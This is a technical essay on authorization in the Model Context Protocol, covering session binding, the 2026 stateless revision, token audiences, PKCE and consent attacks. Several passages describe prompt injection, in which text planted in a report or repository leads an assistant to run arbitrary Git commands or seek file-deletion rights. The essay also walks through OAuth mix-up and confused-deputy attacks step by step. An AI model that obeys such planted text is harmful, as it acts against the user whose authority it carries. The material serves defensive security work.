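Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), developers of stdio servers should take credentials from the environment (the settings that the operating system passes to a program when it starts) instead of using MCP's OAuth procedure. A server that reads Ana's API key at startup and uses it for every call follows this advice, but it also matches the description of AuthCache. If the server runs on Ana's laptop and only her assistant can call it, no other caller can inherit her access.

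Huang and colleagues acknowledge that an attack may not succeed against every server. But they do not separate their results by transport, and their dynamic tests treat the difference between local and network servers as a problem for the proxy to remove. They did not test deployed systems, for ethical reasons. In January, they began reporting some of the flaws privately to developers.

Huang and colleagues' own examples show why the transport matters. One is git-mcp, a server that passes an agent's arguments to the version-control program Git. They describe it as effectively an open endpoint for running commands remotely. But the package's public description, PyPI's *Git MCP*, presents it as a tool for repositories on the user's own machine, and its sample configuration has the host launch it locally. A remote stranger could call it only if somebody had made it reachable over a network.

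Two other servers can run either locally or remotely. One reads and posts Slack messages, and the other reports what a company spends on Amazon's cloud service, AWS. Each logs in with powerful credentials when it starts and uses them for every call. The Slack server's instructions, *slack mcp*, give a stdio configuration with the credentials in the environment and an option for network transports. Glama's *AWS Cost Explorer and Amazon Bedrock Model Invocation Logs MCP Server* describes both a local and a remote setup. Changing one setting from `stdio` to `sse` turns the AWS server from a private tool into a service that listens on port 8000. A copy of the instructions, *AWS Cost Explorer & Bedrock Logs*, warns users not to send or receive sensitive data over MCP because the protocol includes no authentication. By MCPAuthChecker's standard, the code is equally insecure in both setups, but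 strangers can call the server only in the remote one.

A local server that uses HTTP can still have a second caller that its user doesn't know about. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (He, Patel and Wang, 2026) collects 24 confirmed MCP flaws from the CVE catalogue, two of which allow DNS rebinding. In this attack, a malicious web page changes the network address behind its own domain name so that a visitor's browser sends the page's requests to a server on the visitor's machine. A stdio server avoids this attack because it has no network address.

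Telling callers apart also does not stop prompt injection, which works through the legitimate caller. He and colleagues describe a flaw in Anthropic's official Git server in which text planted where the model would read it could lead the model to supply arguments that ran arbitrary commands. The request came from the user's own agent, so checking the caller would not have helped. Anthropic fixed the flaw by cleaning the arguments. He and colleagues attribute 18 of their 24 flaws to poor input validation and only four to inadequate access control. The CVE catalogue contains only flaws that someone chose to report, so these counts do not refute the 46.4%, but they suggest that unbound approvals make up a small part of the MCP flaws reported so far.

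The sample is also weak evidence of how much the servers are used. Part of it comes from *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2025), which collected listings from six online marketplaces and discarded more than half as invalid or of low value. Of the 8,060 servers that remained, 21.9% had been inactive for over a year. Huang and colleagues count an abandoned experiment the same as a server with thousands of users, and 85% of their projects have 50 stars or fewer. The 46.4% is best read as the share of published server projects in which MCPAuthChecker found no reliable check on the individual call. How many of them expose anyone depends on where people run them, and scans of live servers, such as *Exposed by Design* (2026), can measure that better.

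### Binding the approval to a session

One of the two defences Huang and colleagues discuss is to run servers in a sandbox, where the operating system blocks files, commands and network addresses that the server does not need. This limits the damage but, as they note, does not remove the confusion. The contractor could still read any report that the sandbox allows the server to read.

They consider binding each approval to a session a more direct defence. In the versions of MCP they studied, a client began with an `initialize` message. In their design, only this message can create a session, in which the server stores the OAuth token, the client's identity and the connection. When a tool call arrives, the server looks up the session for that connection and uses its token. If there is no session, the server refuses the call.

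This corrects the central mistake in the shared approval. The server no longer keeps a single record that authorization is complete, so a new connection starts with no authority, and a call over one connection cannot use a token stored for another. In the earlier trace, the contractor's agent would have to go through initialisation before step 5, giving the server a chance to identify the caller.

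The sample code makes poor use of that opportunity. It reads a token and a client identifier from one file on the server, compares the identifier with a name that the caller supplies, and creates the session if the two match. Any caller that knows the expected name can supply it, much as anyone could supply an administrator's email address to ServiceNow. The name, like a token without a subject, also cannot distinguish Ana from the contractor if both use the company's assistant, so the code copies the same token from the file into both sessions. If that token is Ana's, the contractor again reads the report with her authority, this time through a properly initialised session.

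A sound version would identify both the user and the client from a credential the server has verified, and store each approval under that pair. Similarly, Model Context Protocol recommends that servers that send users to another company's login keep a list of the clients each user has approved. If such a server records consent in a browser cookie, the protocol requires the cookie to name the specific client, not just record that the user consented.

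The server would also have to repeat the verification on each call. The sample code compares only at initialisation, and afterwards accepts any call whose connection has an entry. If Ana withdraws her approval in the meantime, nothing in the session changes. Over HTTP, the server also needs an identifier to recognise the connection, and a stranger who copies it is in the same position as the attacker with Ana's session ID. Checking the token on every request, as MCP's authorization rules already required, addresses both problems. This check also still applies in the stateless protocol announced in Model Context Protocol's *2026 07 28 release candidate* (2026), which has no initialisation step in which to create a session.

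## The 2026 MCP revision that removed sessions

On July 28, 2026, the maintainers of MCP released version 2026-07-28, which removes sessions from the protocol. It drops the `initialize` message and the session ID used in the previous version, 2025-11-25. A server that kept a user's approval in a protocol session now has to keep it somewhere else and find another way to determine whose approval applies to a call.

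### One tool call in both versions

Suppose Ana's assistant reads the third-quarter report through the file tool server over HTTP. Under 2025-11-25, this takes four steps.

1. The client sends `initialize` with the protocol version it wants to use, its own name and its capabilities, meaning the optional features it supports.
2. The server replies with its version and capabilities. If it uses sessions, it adds a session ID in a header called `Mcp-Session-Id`.
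3. The client confirms that it is ready.
4. The client sends the tool call with the session ID, and the server looks up what it has stored under that ID.

Under the 2026-07-28 revision, the client sends only the tool call. The details that used to go into `initialize` now go into `_meta`, a metadata field in the body of every request. A client can call `server/discover` first to learn the server's capabilities, but it does not have to.

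Two Specification Enhancement Proposals (SEPs), documents that propose changes to MCP, produced this result. *Make MCP Stateless* (SEP-2575; Hefner and Roth, 2025) removed the initial exchange, and *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles* (SEP-2567; Alexander, 2026) removed the session and its header. *Key Changes* (Model Context Protocol, 2026), the official list of differences from the previous version, includes both.

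| Information | 2025-11-25 | 2026-07-28 |
|---|---|---|
| Client's name and capabilities | once, in `initialize` | with every request |
| Session ID | with every later request, if the server issues one | none |
| Access token, if the server requires one | with every request | with every request |
| Data kept between calls | often under the session ID | under a state handle, which the client passes as a tool argument |

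The access token is in the same place in both versions. Vaswani (2026), in *Migrate Sessions to Stateless Requests with MCP 2026-07-28*, notes that issuing a session ID was always the server developer's choice. A protected server that used only the session ID to decide whether to allow a request was therefore ignoring the access token, which was better evidence in the same message. The revision removes the session ID, but developers still have to write the code that checks the token.

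### Scaling as the main reason

The maintainers' main reason was scaling. A busy service runs several copies of its server behind a load balancer, which distributes incoming requests among them. If only one copy knows a client's session, the client's later requests have to reach that copy. Suppose there are *n* copies and the balancer picks one at random for each request. The chance that *k* later requests all reach the right copy is

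(1/*n*)ᵏ.

With three copies and five calls, that is 1 in 243.

Operators could work around this by configuring the balancer to send each client to the same copy every time, but that can load the copies unevenly and loses the session if that copy fails. They could also put all sessions in a shared store, but that is one more system to run. Hefner and Roth call load balancing the most critical problem with the old design. In the announcement of the final version, Model Context Protocol (2026) describes statelessness as a change that developers had requested for reliability and scale. Google, which wanted MCP to handle millions of simultaneous queries, gives the same reason in *Scaling AI Agent Infrastructure with the MCP Stateless Updates*.

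Alexander adds that nobody could tell how long a session would last, a reason that matters more for permissions. ChatGPT opened a new session for every tool call, and Claude's web application did so until recently. Most desktop applications opened one at launch and kept it until the user quit, while web applications typically opened one per page load. A server developer who stored something for the session could not know whether it would last for one call or a whole working day.

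Sessions also made tool lists hard to reuse. A server could offer different tools in different sessions, so an agent that started 20 helper agents, each connected to the same 10 servers, needed 200 requests to learn which tools existed. Without sessions, 10 requests are enough, because the helpers can share the lists. A server may still show different tools to different users, but only based on the credentials in the request.

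Alexander expected few servers to need much work. He reports a survey of 1,000 randomly chosen open-source MCP servers in which a language model classified how the code used session IDs. The survey found no application-level reference to them in 90.0% of the projects. Another 2.5% stored application data under the session ID, and 0.5% tied login data to it. Like Huang and colleagues' sample, the survey counts projects, so it does not show how many people use the servers that have to change.

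Hefner and Roth's proposal makes security a condition that the new design must meet. Without the initial exchange, they write, a server must authenticate and authorize every request independently, and developers must make sure that removing the exchange does not also remove authentication. That warning is aimed at servers like the one in Huang and colleagues' sample code, which compared identities only at initialisation.

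Sessions will not disappear at once. The maintainers call the revision a breaking change. Vaswani says it is not, because a server built with the new TypeScript SDK can answer both old and new clients. Vaswani's own account supports the maintainers, though, because the new server gives old clients no session. A developer whose old clients need one must run the old server alongside the new one, and the advice about random session IDs and owner checks still applies to the old server.

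### What a request declares and what a server can verify

A request under the 2026-07-28 revision contains more information about its sender than before, but the client writes most of it. The `clientInfo` field gives the client's name and version. Hefner and Roth's proposal required this field, but the final version only recommends it. Either way, a program can put any name there. If the file tool server gave extra access to every client that called itself "finance assistant", a stranger could get that access by using the same name.

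The new HTTP headers are also the client's own statements. `Mcp-Method` names the type of request, such as a tool call, and `Mcp-Name` names the tool. They repeat information from the request body so that a gateway, a server in front of the tool servers, can direct traffic without reading the body. According to Model Context Protocol's announcement, gateways can "route and authorize on headers directly". *Governance as Infrastructure* (Nwodo and Garg, 2026) more cautiously treats the headers as routing hints, which a gateway may use for a coarse decision once it has authenticated the caller.

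Nwodo and Garg rightly advise operators to treat a mismatch between a request's headers and body as a security event. Suppose a gateway lets the contractor use the read tool but not the delete tool. The contractor's agent sends a request with "read" in the header and "delete" in the body. The gateway checks only the header, so it lets the request through. The protocol requires the tool server to reject a request whose headers and body don't match, but if the server skips this comparison, the contractor can delete files.

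Even an accurate header gives a gateway only part of the information it needs to authorize a call. The header identifies the tool, but the rules may depend on the file. The revision lets a server ask clients to copy chosen arguments into further headers, so a gateway could also see the file name, but it would still need a verified identity to know whether the caller may open that file. The gateway can reject plainly forbidden calls, but the tool server has to make the decision based on the actual arguments.

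An access token is different because an authorization server issues it and the client does not write its contents. The tool server can check who issued the token, whether it has expired and whether its audience is this server. Model Context Protocol's current security guidance forbids servers from accepting tokens issued for another service. A token that passes these checks is evidence that someone granted the authority it describes, but the server still has to check whether the grant covers the call.

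Confirmations need similar care. Some tools have to ask the user a question during a call. In the new version, the server returns the question with a value called `requestState`, and the client resends the original call with the answer and that value. Any copy of the server can then continue, because the request contains what it needs. In the example published with the release candidate, the server asks whether to delete three files. The `requestState` is ordinary Base64, a reversible text encoding, and decodes to a step number and the three file names.

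A client could decode that value, add more file names and encode it again. A server that deletes the files listed in the returned value should therefore sign the value before sending it and check the signature when the client returns it. The signature would ensure only that the answer applies to the files the server asked about. It would not prove that Ana said yes, because the answer also comes from the client.

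The connection doesn't identify anyone either. Under a pre-release text of the new Model Context Protocol specification, a client may send unrelated requests over one connection, and servers must not treat the connection as a continuing conversation. The rule also covers stdio, where a single process may serve several of a user's conversations.

### State handles

Many tools have to remember something between calls. Alexander's example is a shopping basket. Under the old version, a server could keep one basket per session, and `add_item` would put the item in that session's basket. Under the new version, the agent first calls `create_basket`, which returns a state handle, an identifier such as `bsk_a1b2c3`. The agent then passes the handle to `add_item` and `checkout` as an ordinary argument. The protocol has no special field for state handles and does not distinguish them from other text.

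Handles give an agent more control over what it shares. Suppose an agent has several helpers looking for products on different websites. They should fill one basket, but each needs its own browser. A shared session would make them share a browser and interfere with each other, while separate sessions would give them separate baskets. With handles, the main agent gives all the helpers the same basket number and lets each create its own browser.

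The drawback is that handles, unlike session IDs, enter the model's context, so they end up in chat histories, instructions to other agents and text that people copy and paste. Anyone who reads Ana's messages in the shared channel may learn her basket number. Model Context Protocol's guidance therefore forbids servers from treating possession of a handle as authentication. As with sessions, it recommends a storage key that includes the verified user ID.

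Suppose the company has a purchasing tool that works this way.

1. Ana's assistant calls `create_basket`. The server verifies her token, which contains the user ID `u17`. It stores an empty basket under `u17:bsk_a1b2c3` and returns `bsk_a1b2c3`.
2. The assistant adds a laptop. The server takes `u17` from the token again, combines it with the basket number and finds the basket.
3. The contractor copies the number from the channel and has an agent call `checkout` with it.
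4. The server verifies the contractor's token, which is genuine and contains the user ID `u42`. It looks for `u42:bsk_a1b2c3`.
5. No basket exists under that key. The server gives the same answer as for a number that it never issued.

A server that looked up the basket by `bsk_a1b2c3` alone would find Ana's basket at step 4 and place the order, even though it had just verified the contractor's token. The Python SDK's sessions had the same flaw. Nwodo and Garg warn that developers who leave out the check will replace one kind of hijacking with another.

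The guidance still does not prohibit the faulty server's error. Its ban concerns authentication, and the server did authenticate the contractor. The server failed to check whether the basket belonged to the contractor, a check the guidance only recommends. Alexander's principle that possession is not authorization would cover this case, but he offers it as optional design advice.

Alexander says a benefit of handles is that a user can pass one to a colleague, but keying the data to one user also conflicts with this. Under the strict rule, the server refuses a colleague who presents Ana's number, just as it refuses the contractor. The helper agents are unaffected if their tokens name Ana as the user. To support sharing with other people, the server needs a list of the users who may open each basket, and it must check that the verified user is on that list. Alexander compares this to Google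 Docs, whose addresses are no secret because access depends on the list.

A server that doesn't authenticate users has no user ID to put in the key. For such a server, Alexander advises using handles that expire and are as random as JFrog recommends for session IDs. Tools that list handles are especially risky there, because the server cannot tell which handles belong to the caller. Similarly, the maintainers removed a function that listed a client's long-running tasks because, without sessions, they could not safely limit what it returned.

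### Why permission should follow a verified identity

When a server reuses a permission stored in a session, it relies on an earlier decision, and the principal, the delegation or the facts behind that decision may have changed since then. A server that identifies the principal on every call can look up each of these again.

The assumption about the principal fails when people share a connection, as Ana and the contractor may do through their chat channel. If the permission belongs to the identity in the token rather than the session, the result depends on whose token the assistant attaches, so the assistant must keep the two users' tokens apart. Removing the session lets the server see which token an agent chose on each call, but it does not ensure that the agent chose the right one.

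Sessions also give a permission an arbitrary length. Suppose Ana approves access "for this session". Her approval covers only one call if the client opens a new session for each call, but it covers every conversation in a desktop application until she closes it. An approval recorded for Ana and the assistant can instead have an expiry date that she or her company sets, and it lasts until that date in either client.

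Roles also change while connections stay open. If each call identifies Ana as the user, the server can look up her current department in the personnel system. It can't do that if it has stored only "this session may read finance reports". Saltzer and Schroeder's objection to reusing the results of earlier checks also applies to tokens, if a token contains her department and the server relies on it until the token expires.

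Revoking access is harder when a server runs as many copies. To cut off Ana's access, an administrator has to find all her sessions. There may be dozens, particularly if a client opens one for each call, and some may exist only in one copy's memory. If every copy instead checks her identity against the same rules, the administrator changes one rule. A shared session store also solves the problem of separate memories, but the administrator still needs an index of Ana's sessions, which is accurate only if the server correctly recorded who opened each one.

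The same record matters after an incident. A log entry showing that session 1868 deleted the report is useful only if the company can still find out who was using the session at the time. If two people used it, a table that lists one owner per session gives the wrong name for the other person's calls. If each log entry includes the verified user and client, the company can identify them without the table.

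Identity alone still does not stop a hijacked assistant, but the server must know that a deletion request is made on Ana's behalf before it can compare the deletion with what she delegated.

### An invented timeline for a withdrawn permission

The following times are invented. Ana's assistant begins reading finance reports at 9:00, and an administrator withdraws her permission at 10:05. Three servers handle the same calls differently.

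- The first checks her permission at 9:00, opens a session that lasts until 17:00 and does not check again.
- The second has no sessions and accepts tokens that last five minutes. The assistant obtained its current token at 10:03. The authorization server checks Ana's permission whenever it issues a new one.
- The third also has no sessions, but on every call it asks a policy decision point whether Ana may read the file now.

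| Time of call | All-day session | Five-minute token | Live policy check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:04 | allow | allow | allow |
| 10:06 | allow | allow | deny |
| 10:09 | allow | deny | deny |
| 16:59 | allow | deny | deny |

Ana's assistant keeps access for 6 hours and 55 minutes after the withdrawal with the session, and for three minutes with the token. Three minutes is short for a person, but an agent that makes one call per second can read 180 files in that time.

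In general, let *L* be the lifetime of a token and *d* the time that a withdrawal takes to reach the system that makes the decision. A server that relies only on the token can go on allowing calls for up to

*d* + *L*

after the withdrawal. With a live check, the limit is *d*. That is not always zero, since the policy decision point may itself work from a copy of the rules that is some seconds old.

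Removing sessions changes none of these quantities. If the second server accepted tokens that lasted until 17:00, its column would match that of the all-day session, even though it would verify the token on every call and comply with the new protocol. Short tokens don't help either if the authorization server renews them without checking whether Ana still has permission. The first server could keep its session and still refuse the call at 10:06 if it consulted the policy decision point on every call. Hefner and Roth require a server to authorize every request but set no limit on the age of the facts it uses.

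Even a live permission check at the start of each call would not stop work already in progress, such as a long export that the assistant began at 10:04 and that is still running at 10:05. Under MCP's optional extension for long-running tasks, the client repeatedly requests progress and results. The server can check Ana's permission again at each request and withhold the result, but it must cancel the export to stop it.

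### What sessions did well

The strongest case for sessions is for those that begin with proper authentication. *SMCP* (Hou, Wang et al., 2026) proposes an extension of MCP that gives every user, agent, tool and server a digital identity, with a registry that admits only components it can verify and trace. The two sides of a connection authenticate each other when they open it. Every later operation is linked to a security context with details of identity, delegation and risk, and the system applies its access rules and keeps an audit log.

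Such a connection is much better evidence than an `Mcp-Session-Id`, which a server could give to anyone. It also shows that sessions and identity are not strict alternatives, because a session can carry a verified identity to every call. Hou and colleagues support the design with example uses and a list of the threats that each part should reduce. Their paper also lists revoked credentials that keep working among the risks of MCP. A verified context can still become outdated, so an SMCP server would need to refresh it to avoid that risk. The registry also limits agents, which could not use a new tool server until someone had registered it.

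Sessions also have a speed advantage, because a server that decides once per session does less work than one that decides on every call. Nwodo and Garg write that a single task can need thousands of decisions and that each has to take less than ten milliseconds, or developers will go back to one powerful credential for everybody. Their ten-millisecond limit is a target, not a measurement. A task with 2,000 decisions takes 10 seconds longer at five milliseconds each and 100 seconds longer at 50 milliseconds each. A slow policy service would therefore delay tasks considerably, while a fast one would usually add little compared with the time the language model spends choosing the calls.

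A server can make fewer authorization decisions by reusing each one for a short time. If it reuses decisions for 30 seconds, an agent that makes one call per second on the same file needs about one decision in that time instead of 30, but withdrawing permission may take 30 seconds longer to have an effect. The stored decision has to include the user, the client, the action and the file. If it includes only the connection, the server has the old problem again. A server could reasonably reuse decisions for reading and make a new one before every deletion.

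Session IDs also gave operators an easy way to group log entries. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body for agent standards, a team at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, first ran its MCP server without sessions. The server worked well, but the team could not tell which clients were making which calls, so it began issuing session IDs for its usage statistics. Alexander replies that this grouping was never reliable. A client that opens a session for each call puts each log entry in a separate group, and a client that never resumes a session starts a new group after each restart. He recommends grouping by the authenticated user or by an identifier attached to the request.

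The new version of MCP has a standard place for such an identifier. It documents how clients and servers pass on W3C Trace Context, a web standard for following one piece of work through several systems. The application that starts the work creates a trace ID, and each program that handles the work records its own part and passes the ID on. If Ana asks for a revenue figure and the assistant makes six tool calls, those calls and the tool server's requests to the file store can all have the same trace ID. A session ID could not link the tool calls to the file store requests, because only the client and the tool server had it.

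Nwodo and Garg point out that a trace ID can't replace an audit trail. Tracing systems often keep only a sample of traces, and only for a short time. They mostly record how long each step took and which step caused which. Nwodo and Garg therefore want every request to produce a lasting record of who acted, for whom and under which policy decision. The record should include the trace ID so that investigators can match records from different systems. The gateway has to write these records too, because calls it refuses never reach the tool server's log.

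The client can also choose or change the trace ID, so two calls with the same ID may come from different users, either by mistake or because someone copied it. Investigators can use the trace ID to find entries that probably belong together, but they need the verified identity in each entry to know who was responsible. Granting access based on a familiar trace ID would be the same mistake as trusting a session ID.

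### When a session bound to an identity is sound

A session is a safe place to keep data if the server never treats the session itself as permission. Besides an owner check that covers both the user and the client, this requires a limit on the age of the facts behind each decision. With *q* and *o*(*s*) again for the verified identity and the session's recorded owner, a protected call may run if

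*s* exists and *q* = *o*(*s*) and the rules permit this action for *q*, on facts no older than *T*.

Here *T* is the longest delay the company will accept after a withdrawal. It may be a minute for reading a report and zero for deleting one. The delegation must meet the same limit as the other facts, so that Ana can withdraw what she granted without waiting for the session to end.

Under these conditions, the session could hold Ana's place in a long report or the results of an unfinished search, and a change in her role would take effect within *T*. An application can build this kind of session on the new protocol by using a state handle as the session ID. The protocol then no longer determines how long the session lasts, and the company can end it when Ana's task is finished.

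A networked server that cannot verify who is calling cannot meet the conditions, so it should offer only tools that any caller may use. A stdio server that only Ana's assistant can reach may identify its user from the process that started it.

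## How an agent obtains permission through OAuth

A server can check identity on every call only if the agent has a credential to send. For an MCP server on a network, the agent normally obtains one through OAuth. Suppose that, under the 2026-07-28 rules, Ana's assistant contacts the file tool server for the first time and has no token for it. *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* (Dissanayaka, 2026) follows an assistant through nearly the same case, and the official specification gives the exact requirements.

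In OAuth's terms, the assistant is the client and the tool server is the resource server, which checks tokens. A separate authorization server logs Ana in, asks for her consent and issues the tokens. In this example, that server is the company's identity provider, at the invented address `login.example`. Ana is the resource owner, and the token lets the assistant act with her authority.

### From a refused request to the authorization server

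The assistant sends its first request without a token, and the tool server refuses it with the HTTP status 401. The response normally includes the address of a metadata document and the scope (a named permission, such as `files:read`) that the assistant needs. If the response doesn't include the address, the assistant looks for the document at a standard location on the server. The document lists the authorization servers that the tool server relies on, so the assistant can find where to send Ana.

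The assistant then fetches the authorization server's metadata, which gives the addresses for logging in and for obtaining tokens. It must check that the issuer in the metadata, which is the server's identifier, is identical to the one it used to find the metadata. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Server Discovery* (2026) gives an example in which a client must reject metadata from `attacker.example` that lists `honest.example` as the issuer. Without this check, an attacker could publish false addresses under an honest server's name.

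A malicious tool server can still pass the check. Its metadata can include an address inside the operator's network, which the client then fetches. This attack is called server-side request forgery. If the assistant runs in a cloud data centre, one such address can return the machine's cloud credentials. The Model Context Protocol's security guidance recommends that clients require encrypted connections and block private network addresses. Clients must also reject a login address that begins with `javascript:`, because opening it could run the attacker's code inside the client.

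### How the authorization server identifies the client

The authorization server needs a client ID to identify the software making the request and determine where it may send the result. Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026) allows three ways to get a client ID.

With pre-registration, someone registers the assistant with the authorization server in advance. This suits a company that chooses its own assistant and tools, but not an assistant that connects to a new server every week. With dynamic registration, the assistant sends a description of itself, and the authorization server creates and stores an ID for it. Dissanayaka objects that the authorization server then has to keep a record of every short-lived client that contacts it. The client also writes its own description, so it can give any name, as it can in `clientInfo`.

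The 2026 revision deprecates dynamic registration in favour of client ID metadata documents. With these, the client ID is the web address of a small file that the assistant's developer publishes. The file repeats the ID and lists the client's name and its redirect addresses, the places where the client may receive the result of a login. The authorization server fetches the file and checks that

- the ID in the file matches the file's address exactly,
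- the file contains the required fields, and
- the redirect address in the request is on the file's list.

It may also accept only files from domains it trusts. Together these checks stop a stranger from starting a login in the assistant's name and having the result sent to their own website, because only someone who controls the developer's domain can add an address to the list.

They work less well for programs on a user's machine. A desktop assistant usually receives the login result at `localhost`, an address that means "this computer". A malicious program on Ana's computer can start a login with the real assistant's client ID and wait for the result at `localhost`. The authorization server then fetches the real assistant's file and shows Ana its name. The specification also requires the server to show Ana the redirect address and recommends an extra warning when a client uses only `localhost`,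 but she would see the same warning for the real assistant.

A metadata document therefore identifies a client without proving which agent instance is running. In Otsuka and colleagues' terms, it identifies the software but not the workload. Every copy of the assistant uses the same ID, including the contractor's copy and a copy that planted text has taken over. A client can also sign its token requests with a private key and make the matching public key available through its metadata. This is useful for an assistant on the developer's own servers, but if every desktop copy contained the same private key, anyone with a copy could extract it. Identifying one process requires a credential for that process, such as a SPIFFE certificate.

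Clients that do register must store their credentials under the name of the authorization server that issued them and use them only with that server. Otherwise, an attacker who had taken over a tool server could direct the client to a new authorization server and collect the client's secret when it tried to log in there.

### Login, consent and the authorization code

The assistant now opens Ana's browser at the authorization server's login page. The request contains the client ID, the redirect address, the scope `files:read` and the address of the tool server. Ana logs in, and the authorization server shows her which client is requesting access and what access it is requesting. If she approves, the authorization server sends her browser back to the assistant with an authorization code, which the assistant can exchange for an access token.

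The code passes through the browser, where another program may intercept it. PKCE (Proof Key for Code Exchange) makes an intercepted code useless by itself. Before the login, the assistant creates a random secret *v* and sends only its hash, *h* = SHA-256(*v*), with the login request. A hash is easy to compute but, for a long random secret, practically impossible to reverse. To redeem the code, the assistant sends *v* directly to the authorization server, which issues a token only if

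SHA-256(*v*) = *h*.

A thief who has copied the code, and even *h*, does not know *v*. PKCE shows that the program redeeming the code is the one that started the login. It doesn't protect against the malicious program at `localhost`, because that program started the login itself and chose its own *v*. According to Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations*, a client must refuse to continue if the authorization server's metadata does not show support for PKCE.

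PKCE also does not prevent a mix-up attack, in which the client sends a code from a legitimate authorization server to one that an attacker controls. This can happen if Ana adds a tool server whose authorization server belongs to an attacker.

1. The assistant creates *v* and opens the attacker's login page with *h*.
2. The attacker's page redirects Ana's browser to `login.example`, with the assistant's client ID and the same *h*, but asks for access to the file tool server.
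3. Ana sees her company's usual page and approves. `login.example` sends the code to the assistant.
4. The assistant believes that the code came from the attacker's authorization server, so it sends the code and *v* there.
5. The attacker redeems both at `login.example` and receives a token for Ana's files.

The issuer check stops this after step 3. Before opening the browser, the assistant records which issuer it expects. `login.example` includes its identifier in the `iss` field of its response. The assistant compares the two character by character, finds that they differ and discards the code. It must also check error responses this way and, if the identifiers differ, not show the error text, because an attacker could use it to mislead Ana.

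Version 2026-07-28 requires clients to make this comparison whenever `iss` is present, but only recommends that authorization servers send it. If the field is missing, the client rejects the response only if the authorization server's metadata indicates that the server sends it. This check therefore does not protect Ana if her company's authorization server does not send `iss`. A future version of Model Context Protocol is expected to make the field mandatory.

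### A token for one server

The `resource` parameter in the login request contains the tool server's address. The assistant must send this parameter both in that request and when it exchanges the authorization code for a token, even if the authorization server does not advertise support for it. An authorization server that supports the parameter makes that address the token's audience.

Suppose a programming error makes the assistant present its token for the file tool server to the company's calendar server. Both servers trust `login.example`. The token names Ana as the user, `files.example` as the audience and `files:read` as the scope, and it expires in five minutes.

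| What the server checks | File tool server | Calendar server |
|---|---|---|
| `login.example` issued the token | pass | pass |
| The token has not expired | pass | pass |
| The audience is this server | pass | fail |
| Result | go on to check the scope | refuse with 401 |

The calendar server must refuse the token because nobody granted the assistant access to the calendar, even though the token is genuine and Ana may well have permission to use the calendar herself. If the server skipped the third check and accepted any valid company token as a login, the assistant could read Ana's appointments although she had approved only file access.

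The same check protects against malicious tool servers, which is why the June 2025 version of MCP made the `resource` parameter mandatory for clients. An attacker can set up a tool server that lists `login.example` as its authorization server. If Ana approves access, the assistant obtains a genuine company token and sends it to the attacker. The file tool server rejects this token because its audience is the attacker's server. If the token had no audience, the attacker could use it to read Ana's files.

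This depends on the authorization server putting the audience in the token and the receiving server checking it. If the authorization server ignores the `resource` parameter, the tool server must find another way to verify that the token is meant for it, or reject the token.

Once the token passes, the file tool server checks whether the scope covers reading, applies the company's rules for Ana and this report, and runs the call. The assistant must send the token in a header, not a web address, because programs often log addresses.

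### Why the tool server must not forward the token

To read the report, the tool server has to call the file store, which also requires a credential. The specification forbids the easiest solution, token passthrough, in which the server forwards the token that the assistant sent.

Ana's token names the tool server as its audience, so passthrough would work only if the file store accepted tokens meant for another service. That would remove the check that stopped the calendar server. An attacker who took over any one of the services could then use the tokens that service received at all the others. The assistant could also send its token directly to the file store, bypassing any limits or logging the tool server applies. Investigations would be harder too, because the file store's log could attribute the tool server's requests to the assistant.

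The tool server must instead act as an OAuth client of the file store and obtain a second token with the file store as its audience. MCP's core rules do not specify whose authority that token should represent. If it belongs to a service account with access to every file, the tool server is in the same position as Hardy's compiler and must enforce Ana's limits itself. If the token represents Ana, the file store can enforce them, but someone has to obtain her consent, and passing her authority through several agents raises further problems.

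### Consent recorded for the wrong client

Some tool servers obtain the second token by sending the user to the downstream service's login page. Suppose the file store belongs to another company, and the tool server runs its own authorization server for the assistants that use it. The tool server uses one fixed client ID with the file store, whichever assistant is behind the request. When Ana first approves access, the file store puts a cookie in her browser so that she doesn't have to approve it again, and an attacker can exploit that cookie.

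1. The attacker registers a client of their own with the tool server, with a redirect address at the attacker's website.
2. The attacker sends Ana a link that starts a login for this client, and she clicks it.
3. The tool server sends her browser on to the file store under its usual client ID.
4. The file store finds the cookie and skips the consent page. It returns a code to the tool server, which exchanges it for a token to Ana's files.
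5. The tool server creates an authorization code of its own and sends it, through Ana's browser, to the attacker's website.
6. The attacker exchanges that code for an access token and calls the tool server as Ana.

The tool server is a confused deputy because it acts on behalf of a client Ana never approved, using the access she gave the server. The file store's cookie records only that she trusts the tool server. PKCE does not stop the attack because the attacker started the login and knows *v*.

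To prevent this, the tool server must check the per-client record of consent mentioned earlier before it sends anyone to the file store. If Ana has not approved this client, the tool server shows its own consent page with the client's name, the permissions and the redirect address. It must also wait for her approval before setting the cookie that links her browser to the rest of the login, because an attacker could otherwise use that cookie to bypass the page.

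Ana can still approve the wrong client. An attacker who registers dynamically can choose a familiar name, so the redirect address is better evidence than the name. The attack can still work without dynamic registration if the tool server accepts metadata documents from any domain, because the attacker can publish one that lists their own redirect address. A separate consent record for each client covers both cases.

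### A request to delete

The assistant's token covers only reading. If Ana asks the assistant to delete some old drafts, the tool server recognises the token but refuses the call with status 403, meaning insufficient permission. The response includes the missing scope, for instance `files:delete`. The assistant can then start a new login request for the wider permission, a procedure called step-up authorization. Ana sees another consent page, and the assistant receives a new token and tries the deletion again. Under the specification, clients should limit such retries so that a refusal does not lead to repeated consent pages.

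An agent that acts for itself has no user to ask. It may request more access from the authorization server or give up. Giving up is the safer default if nobody has planned for the deletion.

If the request came from a planted line in the report, the server returns the same 403. Ana, who asked only for a revenue figure, then sees a page requesting permission to delete files. She might notice that something is wrong, a chance she would not have had if the assistant had requested every permission at the start. But the page gives no reason for the request. If she approves it by reflex, as NIST fears, the authorization server records valid consent.

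Whether an agent starts with little access depends on what the tool server publishes. If the server's first refusal doesn't include a scope, the client should request every scope listed in the server's metadata. If that list includes reading, writing and deleting, an ordinary assistant will then request all three. The Model Context Protocol therefore advises servers to list only the minimum scopes needed for basic use.

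Step-up authorization also tends to widen access over time. The 2026 revision recommends that the client request the scopes it asked for before together with those it now needs. If *P* is the earlier set and *N* the new one, it requests

*P* ∪ *N*.

The client should request the scopes it already has along with the new one, because the server may name only the scope for the current operation, and a token for deletion alone would leave the assistant unable to read. *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) presents this as support for agents that need more permissions during long-running tasks. But the set of scopes never shrinks. After one approved deletion, the assistant's ordinary token also covers deletion, so the server won't return a 403 if another planted line leads the assistant to delete something. Since the rule is only a recommendation, a cautious client could keep a separate,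 short-lived token for deletions.

### Consent given earlier

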